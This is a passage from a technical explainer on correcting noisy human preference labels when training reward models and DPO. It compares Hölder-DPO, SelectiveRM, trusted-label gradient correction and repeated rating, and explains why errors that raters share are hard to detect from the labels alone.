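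This also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If wrong labels have no influence, the model fits only the clean share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that share by adding a scale factor to the model, then flag the least probable labels as errors. When they flipped labels at random in the film-review task, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20%. At a flip rate of 40%, the method estimated only 24%, though 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With a higher $\gamma$, the estimate improved, but the method flagged more labels that were correct.

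In the Hölder-DPO paper's tests, the method earned higher rewards than the others. However, its reward of 0.94 at a 40% flip rate is below the 0.99 that Chowdhury and colleagues report for their method on almost the same task, so the ranking may depend on training details. On a multilingual dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the Hölder-DPO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 58% for standard DPO.

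Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data without adding errors. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, while Cleanlab flagged 39%. Removing the comparisons that the method flagged improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. In many of those comparisons, both answers gave information in response to a harmful request that a model should refuse. A rater then has no good option, so it isn't clear that these labels are mistakes.

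The theory assumes that a model trained on clean data would give wrong labels a negligible probability. That may be true even of a shared error, but the guarantee applies near the clean model, and training doesn't start there. In DPO, the language model is usually identical to the base model at first, so all the scores are zero and every label has a probability of 50%. Right and wrong labels then get equal weight, so the model learns whichever kind is more common in a recognisable group of comparisons.

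With $\gamma = 2$, the two pushes are equal in size at every probability. By our calculation, if raters choose the wrong output 80% of the time in such a group, the model minimizes the loss by giving that output a probability of 100%. The model could still avoid the error if it first learned the intended rule from other comparisons and applied it to this group. But in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, networks learned patterned errors sooner than scattered ones. The loss also gives less weight to labels from a minority with different values, because those labels look like outliers too.

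### Leaving out labels that contradict similar ones

Pan and colleagues identify suspicious labels by comparing answers with similar meanings. Their method for training reward models, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to move material from one arrangement to another. Here, it matches the labelled answers with the reward model's predictions. Matching answer $i$, with label $r_i$, to the prediction $\hat r_j$ for answer $j$ costs

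$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z_i$ represents the meaning of answer $i$ as a list of numbers, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the label and the prediction. A match is cheap if the answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label to a prediction, while SelectiveRM matches only a share $\kappa$ of the labels and leaves out those that fit the predictions worst. If nine of ten very similar answers have the label "good", the model will tend to predict "good" for all ten. The label "bad" on the tenth then has no close match among the predictions for similar answers, so the method can leave it out. Training repeats the matching as the predictions change and updates the model only on the matched labels. The best $\kappa$ in the experiments was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels,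 so developers need a rough estimate of that share for this method too.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured the prediction error on test labels that they had left unchanged:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

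On HelpSteer, each part of the method achieved most of the gain on its own. Comparing meanings while still matching every label reduced the error to 0.067, and leaving out labels without comparing meanings reduced it to 0.065. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B had a safety score of 0.745 with SelectiveRM, compared with 0.727 with standard reward training.

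The test labels come from the original datasets, so the results measure how well the method removes the added flips, but not whether it removes errors already in the original labels. The representations of meaning came from an existing reward model, which may have its own biases.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail if the noise imitates a systematic pattern, as a shared error does. If raters wrongly approve nine of ten similar padded answers, the nine wrong labels form a consistent pattern, and the method is likely to leave out the one correct label.

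### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Another approach is to get better labels for a small part of the data and use them to estimate the error in the rest. Suppose crowdworkers choose the longer answer in 65% of 10,000 comparisons. Experts label 500 of these and choose the longer answer in 50%, while the crowdworkers chose it in 65% of the same 500. The difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the crowdworkers' bias, and subtracting it from their overall figure gives 50%. If the two groups disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. With only 50 expert labels, the standard error would be nearly 7 points.

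Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to training. Their cheap labels come from a "teacher" model instead of crowdworkers, but the correction works in the same way. At each training step they calculate three gradients, which are the directions in which the labels would change the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient from human labels on the small set, $g_t$ the gradient from the teacher's labels on the same set, and $G_t$ the gradient from the teacher's labels on the large set. They combine them as

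$$\hat g = g_t + a\,(g_h - g_t) + b\,(G_t - g_t)$$

The term multiplied by $a$ corrects the teacher's bias. The term multiplied by $b$ averages to zero because both sets come from the same source, but it reduces random variation by using the large set. If $B$ is the bias in the teacher's gradient, the remaining bias is $(1-a)B$.

Earlier methods fixed $a$ at 1, which removes the bias completely but makes training depend heavily on a few human labels. Frankel and colleagues allow some bias in exchange for less random variation. When the large set is very large, the best choice is

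$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of human labels in each step and $S$ measures the variation in their gradients that the teacher's labels can't explain. If $B^2$ is 0.02 and $S$ is 1, the best $a$ is 0.5 with 50 human labels and 0.91 with 500. In practice the algorithm estimates suitable values of $a$ and $b$ during training.

One experiment trained the scoring layer of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. The model received human labels for 5% of the training comparisons and a teacher model's labels for the rest. One teacher had a random scoring layer. The others were smaller reward models that disagreed with people mainly about style, such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy on held-back human labels.

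| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full bias correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (random) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weakest teachers, pooling all the labels was worse than using the human labels alone. ABC-Align did best in every case, even in the last row, where the teacher agrees with people half the time and so gives no information about which answer is better. The method still gained five points there over using human labels alone, so some of its advantage may come from something else, such as less overfitting to the small human set.

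The experiment treats ordinary human labels as the truth, so it shows that a small set of them can correct a model's departures from human raters. To correct the raters' own error, developers would need labels from people who don't share it. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data also preferred longer answers, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a rater is free of the error.

The trusted comparisons must also be representative. If experts label only the questions they find easy, the correction won't measure the crowdworkers' bias on hard ones. This is the situation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where people are confident only in the easy cases.

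A judge's labels can't replace most of the true labels needed to evaluate very capable models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Trusted labels can also help fit a rater-accuracy model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify how programmers had used AI, and started Dawid and Skene's procedure from 400 human labels. Trusted labels are essential when there are only two raters, because the votes alone can't determine the raters' accuracy. With two possible labels, for example, the votes provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknown numbers.

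### Asking raters again

Developers can also get trusted labels by asking the same raters to judge again, perhaps with more time or help. If a rater errs 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three judgments is wrong about 10% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some comparisons and found that participants were inconsistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better". It therefore tested models only on comparisons in which someone had called an answer "much better".

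This makes the test more reliable but removes many close cases. Raters can also be confidently wrong. A rater who always favours longer answers could well call the longer one "much better" every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% as answers from people with no real opinion and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. Only 9% looked like failures of the rating process, such as careless reading. They argue that a more elaborate noise model is not enough because these cases need different remedies. For example, developers can discard answers from people with no opinion, but should change the question when people form opinions in response to its wording.

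Rewording a prompt can reveal rater errors that repeating it would miss. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to essentially the same request in different technical wording. Among pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Consistency checks still miss a rater who always misreads a criterion in the same way. For such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion. Consistency checks also miss a shared error that persists through repetition and rewording.

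A second judgment is more useful if the cause of the error has been removed, as it was when OpenAI added lines to the robot hand's scene. Developers could give raters extra time or fact-checking tools on a random sample of comparisons and treat the second judgments as trusted labels. If the labels mostly changed in one direction, that would be evidence of a shared error, provided the new procedure didn't introduce its own bias.

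### Can the labels alone reveal a shared error?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for normative assumptions also applies to methods that correct for rater error. If one group of raters mistakes length for accuracy and another values length itself in the same cases, both can give the same labels. A method that receives only the comparisons and labels must then produce the same reward model for both groups, so it can't be right about both.

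A method can still remove a shared error if the error fits the method's assumptions. For example, if 40% of raters favour longer answers and the rest judge correctly, a majority vote over many raters will usually remove the bias. We can't tell from the labels alone which group is right, so the correction depends on the assumption that the majority is.

Knowing exactly how many labels are wrong doesn't tell us which ones to reject. In the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so suppose we choose the shortest rule that contradicts at most 1,000 labels. The intended rule meets this limit and takes 1,000 bits, while the rule that includes the shared error takes 1,200. But suppose, as before, that 200 bits of the intended rule describe the exception for people in crisis, which affects only 50 comparisons. A rule that keeps the error and drops the exception also takes 1,000 bits.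 It contradicts only 50 labels, so it can drop other rare parts of what raters value and become shorter than the intended rule while staying within the limit.

If developers already suspect a particular error, a few trusted labels can show whether it is part of the intended rule. Since the shared error affects 10% of comparisons, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If the trusted raters make no mistakes, one such case is enough to show that the error is not part of the rule. If they sometimes make mistakes, they would have to label more comparisons, but still far fewer than the roughly 1,900 needed to learn the intended rule from scratch.

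| Method | Main assumption | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-accuracy model (Dawid and Skene) | Raters err independently once we know the true label | Random slips, especially those of unreliable raters | Errors that raters share |
| Flip-rate correction (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Every label flips with the same known probability | The average effect of random slips | Errors concentrated in recognisable comparisons |
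| Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa and colleagues) | A model trained on clean data would find wrong labels very improbable | Scattered wrong labels | Errors made by most raters in a recognisable group of comparisons |
| SelectiveRM (Pan and colleagues) | Wrong labels contradict those of similar answers | Isolated wrong labels | Errors that affect similar answers in the same way |
| Trusted labels (Frankel and colleagues) | Trusted labels are correct and cover the same kinds of comparison | Shared errors that the trusted raters don't make | Errors in the trusted labels, and some bias if $a$ is below 1 |
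| Repeated rating | Errors change when a rater judges again | Random slips | Stable habits and shared errors |
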